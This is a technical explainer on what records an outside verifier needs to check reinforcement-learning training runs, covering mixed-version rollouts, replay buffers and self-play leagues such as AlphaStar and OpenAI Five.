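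### How far do mixed answers drift?

Piché and colleagues measured how much mixing versions and keeping the cache alter a model's behaviour. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 222 updates and saved a checkpoint after each one. Starting from checkpoints 0, 100 and 190, they imitated in-flight updates on answers of up to 2,048 tokens. They switched to the next checkpoint after the first 128 tokens and again every 64 tokens after that, up to a maximum lag of 32.

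They compared each mixed policy with the newest checkpoint it used. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

which is zero when two policies give every token the same probability and grows as they move apart. For a choice between two tokens, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 diverge from 0.5 and 0.5 by about 0.02.

At all three stages, the mixed policy stayed close to the newest checkpoint. Answers written entirely by the oldest checkpoint diverged more from it, and the gap widened as the lag grew. This is expected, because most of a mixed answer comes from versions newer than the oldest. Keeping the old cache instead of recomputing it increased the divergence only slightly.

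This is reassuring for training but less so for a verifier, because the measure averages over many tokens and a small average can hide a large change at a few of them. To set a tolerance for honest logs, a verifier would need to know how large the error from a kept cache gets on individual tokens. It would also need to know this for answers far longer than 2,048 tokens, since DeepSeek's model can work with texts of up to a million.

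Other experiments show that training on mixed-version answers can seriously reduce a model's accuracy. Yao and colleagues tested *partial rollout*, in which the actors pause unfinished answers during each update and resume them with the new weights. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 45.9% on four mathematics tests, against 57.3% for the same model trained on-policy. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 53.1% with partial rollout and 62.5% with on-policy training.

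Piché and colleagues, by contrast, found that their model learned as much from each answer with in-flight updates as with conventional training. But their conventional runs made 8 or 16 updates from each large batch of answers, so most of that data was off-policy too. In-flight updates therefore did no worse than a common form of off-policy training, but they were not compared with strictly on-policy training. The two groups also used different models and update rules, which may account for some of the disagreement.

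The remedy that Yao and colleagues propose makes the record more complicated. (Their system is called RollVerify, but it checks data for the learner's benefit and has nothing to do with outside inspectors.) The actor saves the probability of each token under the version that wrote it. After every update, the system computes the same probabilities with the new weights and measures the change at each token as

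$$D_t=\left|\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t)}-1\right|$$

The system first checks the stretches of text that different versions wrote, and cuts the answer at the start of the first stretch whose average change is too large. It then checks the remaining tokens in order and cuts at the first one whose own change is too large. The new version continues from there. For example, if a token's probability had risen from 0.2 to 0.6, $D_t$ would be 2, and the system would delete that token and everything after it if the threshold were 2 or lower.

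With this procedure, the 8-billion-parameter model recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, averaging 57.2%. But the finished answer omits some of what the actors wrote. The procedure kept the words from version 7 to which version 8 gave similar probabilities and cut the others. Even a correct list of which version wrote each surviving word would leave out this selection, so a transcript would also have to account for the cuts.

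### Counting lag token by token

When several versions write one answer, "the lag of the answer" has no obvious meaning. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, define lag for each token. If version $v_t$ wrote token $t$ and the learner uses the answer to update version $j$, that token's lag is $j-v_t$. For an answer $\tau$ of $T$ tokens, the mean lag is

$$\bar k(\tau;j)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(j-v_t)$$

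Let $c$ be the learner's version at the moment the answer is complete. Adding and subtracting $c$ inside the sum splits the mean into two parts:

$$\bar k(\tau;j)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)}_{\text{gained during generation}}+\underbrace{(j-c)}_{\text{gained while waiting}}$$

Suppose that versions 7, 8 and 9 each write a third of an answer. The learner is still at version 9 when the answer is complete, but it doesn't train on the answer until step 12, when it updates version 12.

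| Part of the answer | Version | Lag from generation | Lag from waiting | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Second third | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Last third | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The mean lag is 4, with 1 from generation and 3 from waiting. An answer written entirely by version 8 and used at the same step would also have a mean lag of 4, so a verifier cannot determine from the mean which checkpoints to load. The verifier also needs to know which positions each version wrote, because the same three versions would give a mean lag of 4.7 if version 7 had written 80% of the answer and the other two 10% each.

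The two parts of the lag, generation and waiting, also leave different evidence. A verifier who has the old checkpoints can test whether version 7 plausibly wrote the first third of the answer, but measuring the wait requires a record of when the answer was finished and when the learner used it. If the learner had already reached version 10 when version 9 wrote the last word, perhaps because the new weights were still being sent to the actor, generation and waiting would each account for 2 of the 4 versions of lag.

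Waiting to be used for training can delay an answer more than slow generation does. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the model finished answers faster than the learner could use them. The lag from waiting grew with the backlog, while the lag from generation stayed fairly stable.

Waiting also occurs because many methods score an answer relative to others to the same question. In the arithmetic example, the learner needs all four rewards before it can compute their average. Bai and colleagues compared a method that samples eight answers to each question with one that samples a single answer, and the group method had the larger lag because quick answers had to wait for slow ones. Grouping also means that one version's answers can affect how the learner treats another's. If version 7 wrote three wrong answers and version 9 wrote the right one, version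 7's mistakes affect how strongly the learner reinforces version 9's answer.

### Why the token span is the unit to bind

A transcript needs *binding*, which is evidence that ties each update to the exact data it used, and ties that data to the policy versions that sampled it. A single version number cannot provide this binding for a mixed-version rollout, because it would be false for part of the text. In the example, the label "version 9" would be wrong for two thirds of the answer, and a verifier who tested it would compare those tokens with the wrong checkpoint.

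The learner can also train on only part of a rollout. The system in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* leaves tokens out of the update if their lag is too large. If it had excluded tokens with a lag above 4, the first third of the example answer would have been left out of the update at step 12, but the other two thirds would still have had that text as context.

Labeling each token would solve both problems, and some systems already do this. The actors that Li and colleagues describe record a version number and a probability for every token. But the version changes only when new weights arrive, so many consecutive tokens have the same version number. Recording versions by *token span*, an unbroken stretch of tokens that one version wrote, preserves the same information in less space. If the example answer were 30,000 tokens long, three version numbers and the two positions where the version changed would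 replace 30,000 version labels. Each token's probability would still have to be stored. If the actors kept their caches when the weights changed, the spans must also stay linked and in order, because the probabilities in version 9's span depend on cache entries from versions 7 and 8.

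## What does a replay buffer do to the record?

A replay buffer lets the learner train on the same experience several times, and long after an actor produced it. In IMPALA's standard set-up, a trajectory waits briefly in a queue, goes into one batch and is then discarded. In a buffer, it stays until the system deletes it, and the learner may draw it ten times or not at all. Even if every token span has a correct version label, a verifier cannot work out from the labels alone how a batch was selected. The verifier also needs to know what else was in the buffer at the time, and why the learner drew these items rather than others.

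### From DQN to Ape-X

DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play dozens of Atari games in 2015, kept its million most recent frames and trained on small random batches drawn from them. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so random batches are more varied than batches of frames taken in order.

*Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan et al., 2018) scaled this idea up in a system called Ape-X. Its 360 actors, each on one CPU core, play Atari games and send their experience to a shared buffer, from which a single learner draws. The buffer stores *transitions*, each containing a state, the action the actor took there, the rewards from the next three steps and the state reached after them. The buffer holds about 2 million transitions and the actors add about 12,500 per second, so a transition stays for roughly 160 seconds. The learner updates the weights 19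 times per second, or about 3,100 times in that period. OpenAI Five learned much more slowly even at a lag of 256 updates.

Ape-X can use such old data because its network does not learn action probabilities. It estimates $q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the actors mostly take the action with the highest estimate. The learner moves the estimate for the stored action $A_t$ towards the target

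$$G_t = R_{t+1}+\gamma R_{t+2}+\gamma^2 R_{t+3}+\gamma^3\, q_{\theta^-}(S_{t+3},a^*),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_a q_\theta(S_{t+3},a)$$

where $R$ stands for rewards, $\theta$ for the current weights and $\theta^-$ for an older copy that the learner refreshes every 2,500 updates. The formula does not contain the probability that the actor gave to its action, so the learner needs no importance ratio like V-trace's. (The old policy also chose the next two actions, which can bias the target. Horgan and colleagues leave this uncorrected.)

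Ape-X's data is harder to verify than IMPALA's, which includes a probability for each action that a verifier could test against the old weights. Ape-X's actors report no probabilities, and each transition's key identifies the actor and the game step but not the weight version. The weights alone would not fully determine the behaviour policy, because each actor takes random actions at its own fixed rate, between less than 0.1% and 40%. A transcript would have to add these rates and a log of when each actor copied new weights, which happened about every 2.8 seconds. A verifier with the old weights could then test whether an actor chose the highest-rated action as often as its random-action rate implies.

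### How one priority changes the next batch

Ape-X's learner favours transitions whose target is far from the network's current estimate, because it has more to learn from them. The *priority* $p_k$ of transition $k$ is the absolute size of that difference. The probability of drawing the transition is

$$P(k)=\frac{p_k^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}$$

where the sum runs over everything in the buffer. With $\alpha=0$ all transitions are equally likely. Ape-X uses 0.6.

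Suppose a buffer holds four items with priorities 4, 2, 1 and 1, and $\alpha=1$. The system lays the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number, and picks the item whose stretch of the line contains that number. The table shows the stretches and how they change if item A's priority falls from 4 to 1.

| Item | Priority | Stretch | Priority after the change | Stretch after the change |
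|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0–0.5 | 1 | 0–0.2 |
| B | 2 | 0.5–0.75 | 2 | 0.2–0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0.75–0.875 | 1 | 0.6–0.8 |
| D | 1 | 0.875–1 | 1 | 0.8–1 |

If the random seed produces 0.3 and 0.7, the next update uses A and B. After the change, the same two numbers pick B and C. Deleting A just before the draw would also have given B and C. The learner recalculates the priority of every item it uses, so B and C now get new priorities instead of A and B, and the following draw starts from a buffer with different priorities.

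The buffer's contents, priorities, deletions and random seed are part of the training state, and a transcript must contain them or enough information to reconstruct them. A verifier can repeat an update without this state if the transcript holds the full batch. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), for example, re-trains models on archived batches in their original order. But such an archive does not show what else the learner could have drawn.

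The declared settings do not determine the buffer's state when a batch is drawn. Ape-X's limit of 2 million transitions is soft, since the system always accepts new data and removes the oldest excess in bulk after every 100 updates. The buffer's median size was 2,035,050, so a verifier who assumed exactly 2 million would calculate the sampling probabilities over the wrong set. The learner also fetches up to 16 batches in advance, so it can draw a batch before the latest priorities reach the buffer. The seed fixes the random numbers, but the draw also depends on the order in which the server handled additions, deletions and new priorities.

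Horgan and colleagues used a different deletion rule for simulated robots. Their system deletes transitions at random, with low-priority transitions more likely to be deleted, so an item can stay in the buffer for any length of time. A verifier therefore cannot work out an item's age from the buffer's size.

### Old memory states and new targets

When a network has a short-term memory, as IMPALA's does, the memory's contents are another input that comes from old weights. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, by Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, combines such a network with an Ape-X-style buffer in an agent called R2D2. The buffer stores overlapping sequences of steps, each with the memory contents that the actor's old weights had computed by the start of the sequence. The learner continues from those contents with its current weights. To reduce the mismatch,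 R2D2 first runs the current weights over the opening steps of the sequence without training on them.

A verifier who repeats the update can use the stored memory state without checking it. Checking it is harder because it depends on every earlier step of the episode, so the verifier would have to rerun the episode from the beginning, changing weights at the same steps as the actor did. A key-value cache kept across a weight update poses the same problem, but a replayed memory state may be thousands of updates old.

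Learning targets can be newer than the data. DeepMind's MuZero chooses each move by searching ahead with a learned model of the game, and trains its network to predict the result of the search. A procedure called Reanalyze repeats the searches on stored games with newer weights, so that the learner can train on better targets. Suppose version 100 of the network played a move, version 900 repeated the search, and the learner is now updating version 950. The move has a lag of 850 versions, and its target has a lag of 50. A transcript with one version number per sample would give the wrong lag for one of them. The transcript needs to record both versions and the search settings.

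Ordinary Ape-X has a milder form of this. The learner computes a new target each time it draws a transition, using both its current weights and the copy $\theta^-$. A verifier therefore needs $\theta^-$ too, and a checkpoint with only the current weights is not enough to resume the run.

### Data from outside the run

A buffer sometimes holds data that no policy in the run produced. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* describes an agent for tasks in which rewards are so rare that random exploration seldom finds one. The agent keeps human demonstrations in a second buffer, and each batch mixes them with the agent's own experience. A demonstration has no policy version, so there are no weights to check it against. But it is easier to handle than a rollout in one way, because it exists before training starts and the developer can commit to it in advance,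 as with pre-training data.

Data from an earlier run of reinforcement learning is harder to verify. *RLEP* (2025) first trains a language model with ordinary reinforcement learning, then has the trained model answer each question several times and stores the answers that a checker marks as correct. In a second run, the learner adds some of these stored answers to each group of fresh ones. The developer can commit to the stored answers before the second run so that later changes are detectable, but the commitment does not show which model wrote them or how many wrong answers the developer discarded. The verifier needs a transcript of the first run to check those facts. If that run also used a buffer with older data, the verifier needs records of where that data came from too.

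The stored answers also change how the learner treats the fresh ones, because RLEP computes the average reward over the whole mixed group. In the arithmetic example, the average reward was 0.25, so the correct answer had a factor of +0.75 and each wrong answer had −0.25. Adding two correct answers from storage raises the average to 0.5 and changes the factors to +0.5 and −0.5. The learner now penalizes each wrong answer twice as heavily, although the current policy wrote the same four answers.

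### Replay in language-model training

Researchers were slow to adopt replay for language models. Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, attribute this to a belief that high performance requires fresh, on-policy data. They found that a well-designed buffer greatly reduced the compute used for generation without lowering the model's final performance. A blog summary of their work, *RL Experience Replay* (2026), puts the reduction at up to 40% and gives an example in which a set-up changed from six generating workers and two trainers to five workers and three trainers. If generation and training were exactly balanced in the first set-up, the trainers in the second use each answer 1.8 times on average.

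The same summary gives the theoretical optimum for the average number of uses,

$$y^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{\rho+1/x}}$$

where $\mu$ is the cost of generating an answer relative to training on it, $x$ is the number of updates for which an answer stays in the buffer, and $\rho$ measures how strongly the stored answers are correlated. With $x$ and $\rho$ fixed, generation that costs four times as much makes it best to use each answer twice as often. Developers who train agents on long, expensive tasks thus have the most to gain from a buffer, and inspectors should expect to meet one there.

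*ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with up to 128 GPUs. On mathematics questions, with models of 8 billion parameters or more, its system processed 1.19 to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as the systems it was compared with, and the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models reached similar rewards. The token count includes replayed answers, and part of the gain came from moving GPUs between generation and training, but the 8-billion-parameter model also reached a given reward substantially sooner in wall-clock time. However, a 4-billion-parameter model learned more slowly and ended up worse when training simply reused a fixed share of the previous step's answers.

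ReFlow's settings allow replayed answers to fill up to half of each batch. The actual share depends on how many fresh answers are ready when the learner needs them, so a verifier can learn it only from a log of the run. ReFlow stores a policy version with each sample, but one version number is not enough for the mixed-version rollouts it also produces.

Other designs differ mainly in what they reuse. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) favours individual answers whose rewards were far from their group's average. In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each entry holds the full episode, the probabilities from the behaviour policy, the reward and the step at which the actor collected it. That is much of what a transcript needs, but the system also recalculates every priority once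 per iteration to account for age, so priorities change even for entries the learner never uses.

*RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) uses a rule that is easier to check. When the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, the system replaces that group with the most recently stored useful one. Each reward in such a group equals the average, so the group contributes nothing to the update. Which stored groups are used therefore depends largely on the order in which they arrived. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), the system matched methods that generate extra answers while using about 30% of their generation budget.

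A developer can also store only the questions and have the current policy answer them again, as *Prompt replay* (2026) does. Accuracy rose faster at first than in an ordinary run, but the ordinary run eventually caught up. The transcript would still have to show how the system chose the questions, but replay would add no old answers to trace.

### Checking a draw

A verifier must first establish that each item in a batch was in the buffer when the learner drew it. The log needs to show when the item entered and when the system deleted it, on the same clock as the draws. The verifier must also account for copies, because an item stored eight times is eight times as likely to be drawn. Horgan and colleagues once added each transition eight times so that 32 actors would renew the buffer as fast as 256. The agent did not learn as well as with 256 actors, and the repeated data sometimes did harm.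 R2D2's overlapping sequences contain the same steps twice by design, so a verifier should check copies against the declared rule instead of rejecting them all.

The verifier next checks that the draw followed the rule, by reconstructing the probabilities, applying the logged random number and seeing whether the same item comes out. In a buffer of 2 million transitions, the average item covers half a millionth of the probability range, and small rounding differences across many priorities can add up to a shift of that size. A verifier who recomputes the priorities may therefore select a neighbouring item even when the developer is honest. It is safer to repeat the draw with the logged priorities, which should give an exact match, and to test separately whether those priorities are close to the recomputed ones. Because the second test allows small differences, a developer who already knows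 the random number could adjust a few priorities until the draw selects a preferred item. Committing to the priorities before anyone knows the random number would prevent this.

Omissions are the hardest to detect, because neither check tests whether the list of items is complete. Suppose an actor produces item A in the four-item example and the developer never puts it in the buffer. The random numbers 0.3 and 0.7 then pick B and C, which were both in the buffer, and the draw follows the rule. To notice that A is missing, the verifier needs a record of what the actors produced, separate from the record of what the buffer received.

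Ape-X's keys would help here because they number each actor's steps, so a missing stretch would leave a gap. But gaps can also be innocent, since actors can stop at any time. If the replay server is interrupted, the system discards the whole buffer and resumes training once the actors have supplied a minimum amount of new data (50,000 transitions at the start of an Atari run). An unrecorded crash would look like a large omission, and a developer who wanted to drop 2 million transitions could claim that the server had crashed.

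## How many policies stand behind an update in self-play or league training?

In *self-play*, a policy learns a game by playing against itself or against other policies from the same run. Two policies act in every game, one on each side, although both may use the same weights. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that treats one side as the learner and the opponent's moves as part of the environment.

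Suppose the learner's policy $\pi$ chooses the moves $a_t$ and the opponent's policy $\omega$ chooses the replies $b_t$. Leaving out any chance events, the probability of a whole game $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau)=\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\;\omega(b_t|u_t)$$

where $s_t$ and $u_t$ are what each side sees when it moves. The update uses only the gradient of $\log\pi$, so $\omega$ drops out of the formula. But $\omega$ still affects which games occur and who wins them.

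For example, version 9 of a policy tries a risky opening that wins (+1) unless the opponent finds the one good reply, in which case it loses (−1). If version 9 also plays the other side and finds the reply 90% of the time, the opening averages −0.8, and the learner makes it less likely. Against version 3, which finds the reply only 20% of the time, the opening averages +0.6, and the learner makes it more likely. The importance ratio is the same in both cases because it compares only the learner's own probabilities. A transcript that names only version 9 for these games therefore leaves out the reason the updates went in opposite directions.

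### The best player or the latest one

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without human games, chooses each move using a search guided by its neural network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes three processes that run in parallel.

1. The learner, on 64 GPU workers and 19 parameter servers, trains the network on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. It saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.
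2. An evaluator plays each checkpoint against the best player so far in a match of 400 games. A checkpoint that wins more than 55% becomes the new best player.
3. The best player plays both sides of the next 25,000 training games.

The network that the learner is updating may therefore have played none of the games in its batch. The latest 500,000 games cover 20 rounds of 25,000, so the data for one update can come from up to about 20 best players. In a three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games, or 196 rounds, while the learner produced about 700 checkpoints. A verifier would have at most about 196 game-playing policies to check, and fewer if some of them remained the best player for several rounds.

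The matches also need checking because they decide which policy produces the training data, even though their own games never enter it. If the two players are equally strong and the games are independent, the challenger passes about 2% of the time. A developer who preferred a particular checkpoint could repeat the match until it passed and report only the last attempt. The transcript therefore needs to record every match, including those the challenger failed.

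AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi, has no such match. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that the learner updated continually on 64 TPUs (Google's AI chips), while 5,000 older TPUs played games with its latest weights. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that the games went into a queue and the system dropped the oldest ones.

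In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games over 700,000 training steps, or about 63 per step. If its queue also held 500,000 games, they spanned about 8,000 steps. Those games could have come from about eight versions of the policy if the actors fetched new weights every 1,000 steps, or from thousands if they fetched them after every step. AlphaZero, which dropped AlphaGo Zero's evaluation match between new and old policies, won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. But the systems differed in other ways too, so a developer can't infer from this result how much performance they would lose by keeping such a match to help a verifier.

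### Past opponents in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Berner and colleagues included the older versions because an agent trained only against its latest version can forget how to handle other strategies. Between 80,000 and 172,800 CPUs ran the games, and at least 500 GPUs computed the moves.

Every tenth version joined the pool of past opponents. The run had reached version 220,076 by early April 2019, so the pool would have held about 22,000 policies if the team never removed any. Each has a quality score $q_i$, and the system selects opponent $i$ with probability

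$$p_i=\frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

A new member of the pool starts with the highest existing score. When the current agent beats opponent $i$, that opponent's score falls by $0.01/(Np_i)$, where $N$ is the pool size and $p_i$ is the opponent's chance of selection. When the current agent loses, the score stays the same. In a pool of four, an opponent with a 50% chance of selection loses 0.005 points per defeat, and one with a 5% chance loses 0.05 points. Dividing by $p_i$ keeps opponents from losing points faster just because the system selects them more often.

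To check how an opponent was chosen, a verifier needs either the scores at the time of the choice or all the earlier results in order, as with the priorities in a replay buffer.

### AlphaStar's league

Self-play can also cycle through strategies. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a policy that always adapts to its latest opponent may never improve overall. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, addresses this with a *league*, a population of current and frozen policies that train against one another. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports training 12 learners for 44 days, each with 32 TPUs and 16,000 concurrent games. The learners regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which created almost 900 players.

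| Learners | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins | Return to the starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main exploiters and old main players they can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| 3 main exploiters | Current main agents, or their frozen copies if the exploiter wins too rarely | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always, after adding a copy |
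| 6 league exploiters | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance, after adding a copy |

The main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents, and the league exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares. All the learners start from weights trained to imitate human players.

A central coordinator estimates how often each player beats each other one and uses this table of win rates to arrange games. Learner $A$ meets the frozen player $B$, from a set of candidates $\mathcal{C}$, with probability

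$$P(B)=\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{C\in\mathcal{C}} f(x_C)}$$

where $x_B$ is the estimated probability that $A$ beats $B$. The usual choice, $f(x)=(1-x)^p$ with $p$ above zero, favours the hardest opponents. The alternative, $f(x)=x(1-x)$, favours opponents of about equal strength. Main exploiters use it, as do main agents that are struggling. The example below has three candidates and $p=2$.

| Opponent | Learner's estimated win rate | Chance of selection, hardest first | Chance of selection, equal strength |
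|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.9 | 1% | 18% |
| B2 | 0.5 | 28% | 50% |
| B3 | 0.2 | 71% | 32% |

The win rates come from earlier games, including some that separate machines play only to improve the estimates. An error in the table changes how often the learner plays each opponent, and so changes the training data. If the table gave the learner a win rate of 0.5 against B3 instead of 0.2, B3's share under the usual rule would fall from 71% to 49%. A developer could use false win rates to steer the learner towards or away from certain opponents, and every recorded game would still be genuine. The table also helps determine when exploiters add copies and return to their starting weights. The transcript should therefore include both the table and the game results used to calculate it.

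During training, AlphaStar's value function uses the opponent's observations, including units hidden from the learner, as well as the learner's own. A verifier who repeats an update therefore needs both sides' observations as well as the opponent's moves.

Vinyals and colleagues tested in smaller runs whether all these opponents were necessary. With main agents only, pure self-play reached an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 reached with an even mix of self-play and past opponents. But the agents trained by pure self-play forgot more of how to beat their past versions, and their lowest win rate against any of them averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mix. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating to 1,824. A developer who gave up the league to simplify the transcript would probably get a weaker agent.

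A verifier also could not fairly test the original record by re-running a smaller league, because the learner would face different opponents. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a rebuilt league with one main agent and four exploiters, which generated data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. A single training period would have taken more than ten days if the exploiters had trained for as many steps as AlphaStar's. *TStarBot-X* reports that with fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to keep up with the main agent.

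### Language models as opponents and task-setters

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to train language models to reason. A single model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, with a prompt specifying its side. Over 400 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model's average on eight reasoning tests, mostly in mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although it trained only on games. Training the same model to imitate games played by a 32-billion-parameter model raised the average to 39.7%.

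Their update subtracts a running average of past rewards, kept separately for each game and each side, because the first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage. After a game with reward $R$, the average $b$ becomes $\alpha b+(1-\alpha)R$, where $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1, so $b$ includes results from many earlier versions of the policy. To repeat an update, a verifier needs the value of $b$ at that point as well as the weights and the batch.

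Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents, including Google's Gemini, and found that this worked less well than self-play. Training against Gemini would also be harder to verify, because outside developers do not have its weights to give to a verifier who wants to recompute its moves.

In other systems, one model sets tasks for another, or a single model does both. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes Language Self-Play, in which one model alternates between posing and solving tasks, and two systems that do the same with automatically checked reasoning problems. According to *SPADE* (2026), Self-Questioning Language Models rewards the question-writer for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time.

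Suppose a question-writer under that rule produces the question "What is 17 × 24?" from the arithmetic example. The solver gets one answer in four right, so the question-writer earns a reward. If a later version of the solver got all four right, the question-writer would earn nothing. Each side's update therefore depends on the other side's version. The developer also cannot commit to the questions before the run, because they do not exist yet, and they are one of the few things it could otherwise commit to. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) notes that a system called SPELL adds a third role, in which the model checks the answers. The reward then also depends on the policy version that does the checking, so the transcript has to fix that version, as it would a separate reward model.

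GameSmith, built by Li and colleagues, uses other models to prepare a 4-billion-parameter model's self-play training. One writes the rules of a new game and another writes the code. A model from a different family then codes the same rules independently, and the system rejects the game if the two programs ever produce different outcomes. A 32-billion-parameter teacher plays the accepted games against itself, and the smaller model learns to imitate it before starting its own self-play.

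The smaller model's average on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after imitation and to 64.9% after self-play. The teacher's games accounted for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained, so a transcript of only the self-play stage would omit the policy behind most of the improvement. But the developer can commit to the games and the teacher's moves before self-play begins, as it can with human demonstrations.

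### Following an update back through the league

These dependencies form a graph whose nodes are policy versions, batches of games and win-rate tables. Each batch has arrows from the policies that played in it and from the table used to match them. Each new policy version has arrows from its batch and from the previous weights, and each table has arrows from past results. Every arrow points forward in time, because a policy cannot play before it exists. The graph therefore has no loops, and every path back ends at data or weights from before the run, such as AlphaStar's human games. Paths can also merge. In an earlier AlphaStar league that DeepMind (2019) describes, new competitors branched off from existing ones and so shared their early history.

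Suppose three learners, X, Y and Z, start from the same weights and each freezes a copy after every 100 updates. After 1,000 updates each, the league holds 30 frozen copies. To check X's tenth copy, the verifier starts from X's ninth copy and re-runs the last 100 updates. The games in those updates include moves by Y's seventh copy, which trained against Z's fourth, which trained against X's second.

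If every learner plays all the copies frozen so far, and the verifier follows each path separately, the number of 100-update stretches to re-run for a learner's $g$-th copy is

$$T(g)=1+3\sum_{k=1}^{g-1}T(k)=4^{\,g-1}$$

For the tenth copy, that makes 262,144 stretches, but only 28 are different: the last one and the 27 that produced the earlier copies. The verifier can avoid repetition by checking each frozen copy once and recording its hash. In later checks, it can cite the hash instead of going through the copy's history again, although any mistake in the first check carries over.

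To test whether Y's seventh copy made the recorded moves, the verifier needs only the weights that match the copy's hash and the inputs the copy received, not its training history. The verifier does need that history if the developer also claims that no outside model took part, because a stronger policy from another run could be playing in the league under that copy's name.

The frozen copies take little storage at this scale. AlphaStar had 139 million weights, so 900 copies at four bytes per weight would take about 500 gigabytes.

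But a hash helps only while the copy stays the same. Berner and colleagues changed OpenAI Five's network, inputs or game rules more than twenty times during the run, and whenever the network's shape changed, they had to convert the stored opponents too. A converted opponent has a new hash, even if it plays as before. When the team doubled the size of the network's memory, they set the new weights to small random numbers, which could slightly change an opponent's play. The transcript would need both hashes, the conversion program and its random seed, and the verifier would have to check the conversion.

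When an agent plays a current opponent, no frozen copy of that opponent exists to cite in the transcript. AlphaStar's main agents played at least 35% of their games against current agents, whose actors fetched new weights every 10 seconds. The learner processed about 50,000 steps per second, so a main agent took about 11 hours to complete the 2 billion steps between frozen copies. Its actors could load about 4,000 sets of weights in that time. To check a game against an opponent using one of those sets, the verifier would need a saved copy of the weights or would have to re-run the opponent's training from its last frozen copy.

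## What does re-running an update prove about where its data came from?

Re-running an update can show that the learner calculated it correctly from the recorded inputs, within the tolerance that hardware noise requires. Write the learner's rule as a function $U$:

$$W_{v+1}=U(W_v,\,B,\,p)$$

Here $W_v$ is the weights before the update (together with the optimiser state and settings), $B$ is the batch of tokens and rewards, and $p$ is any probabilities that the actor reported with the batch. As in the arithmetic example, if the learner used the logged $B$ and $p$, a re-run reproduces the logged $W_{v+1}$ no matter what generated the tokens. Which behaviour policy was used can affect this calculation only through $p$, and some update rules don't use $p$.

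### Which probabilities each rule needs

The simple update in the arithmetic example needs only the current policy's probabilities, which the learner computes itself. PPO also needs an old policy. It maximises the average of

$$\min\big(u_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(u_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad u_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $A_t$ (how much better the answer did than expected) are as in AReaL's rule, and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2.

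The old policy in this formula corrects for the fact that another policy sampled the data, and it limits how far one update can move the model. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, separated these two functions. Only the correction requires the behaviour policy, while any recent policy can limit the size of the change, and only its age matters. Decoupled PPO, the rule that AReaL uses, has a separate policy for each function.

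Developers who use ordinary PPO have to choose what to use as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and that choice determines what re-running an update can show.

| Update rule | Probabilities the learner computes | Probabilities the actor reports |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | Current policy | None |
| PPO, old probabilities recomputed | Current policy, policy at the start of the step | None |
| PPO, old probabilities reported | Current policy | Behaviour policy |
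| V-trace | Current policy | Behaviour policy |
| Decoupled PPO | Current policy, policy at the start of the step | Behaviour policy |

None of these rules takes a version number as an input, so a false version label alone never changes the update. Under the first two rules, a false probability doesn't change it either.

### When the learner recomputes the old probabilities

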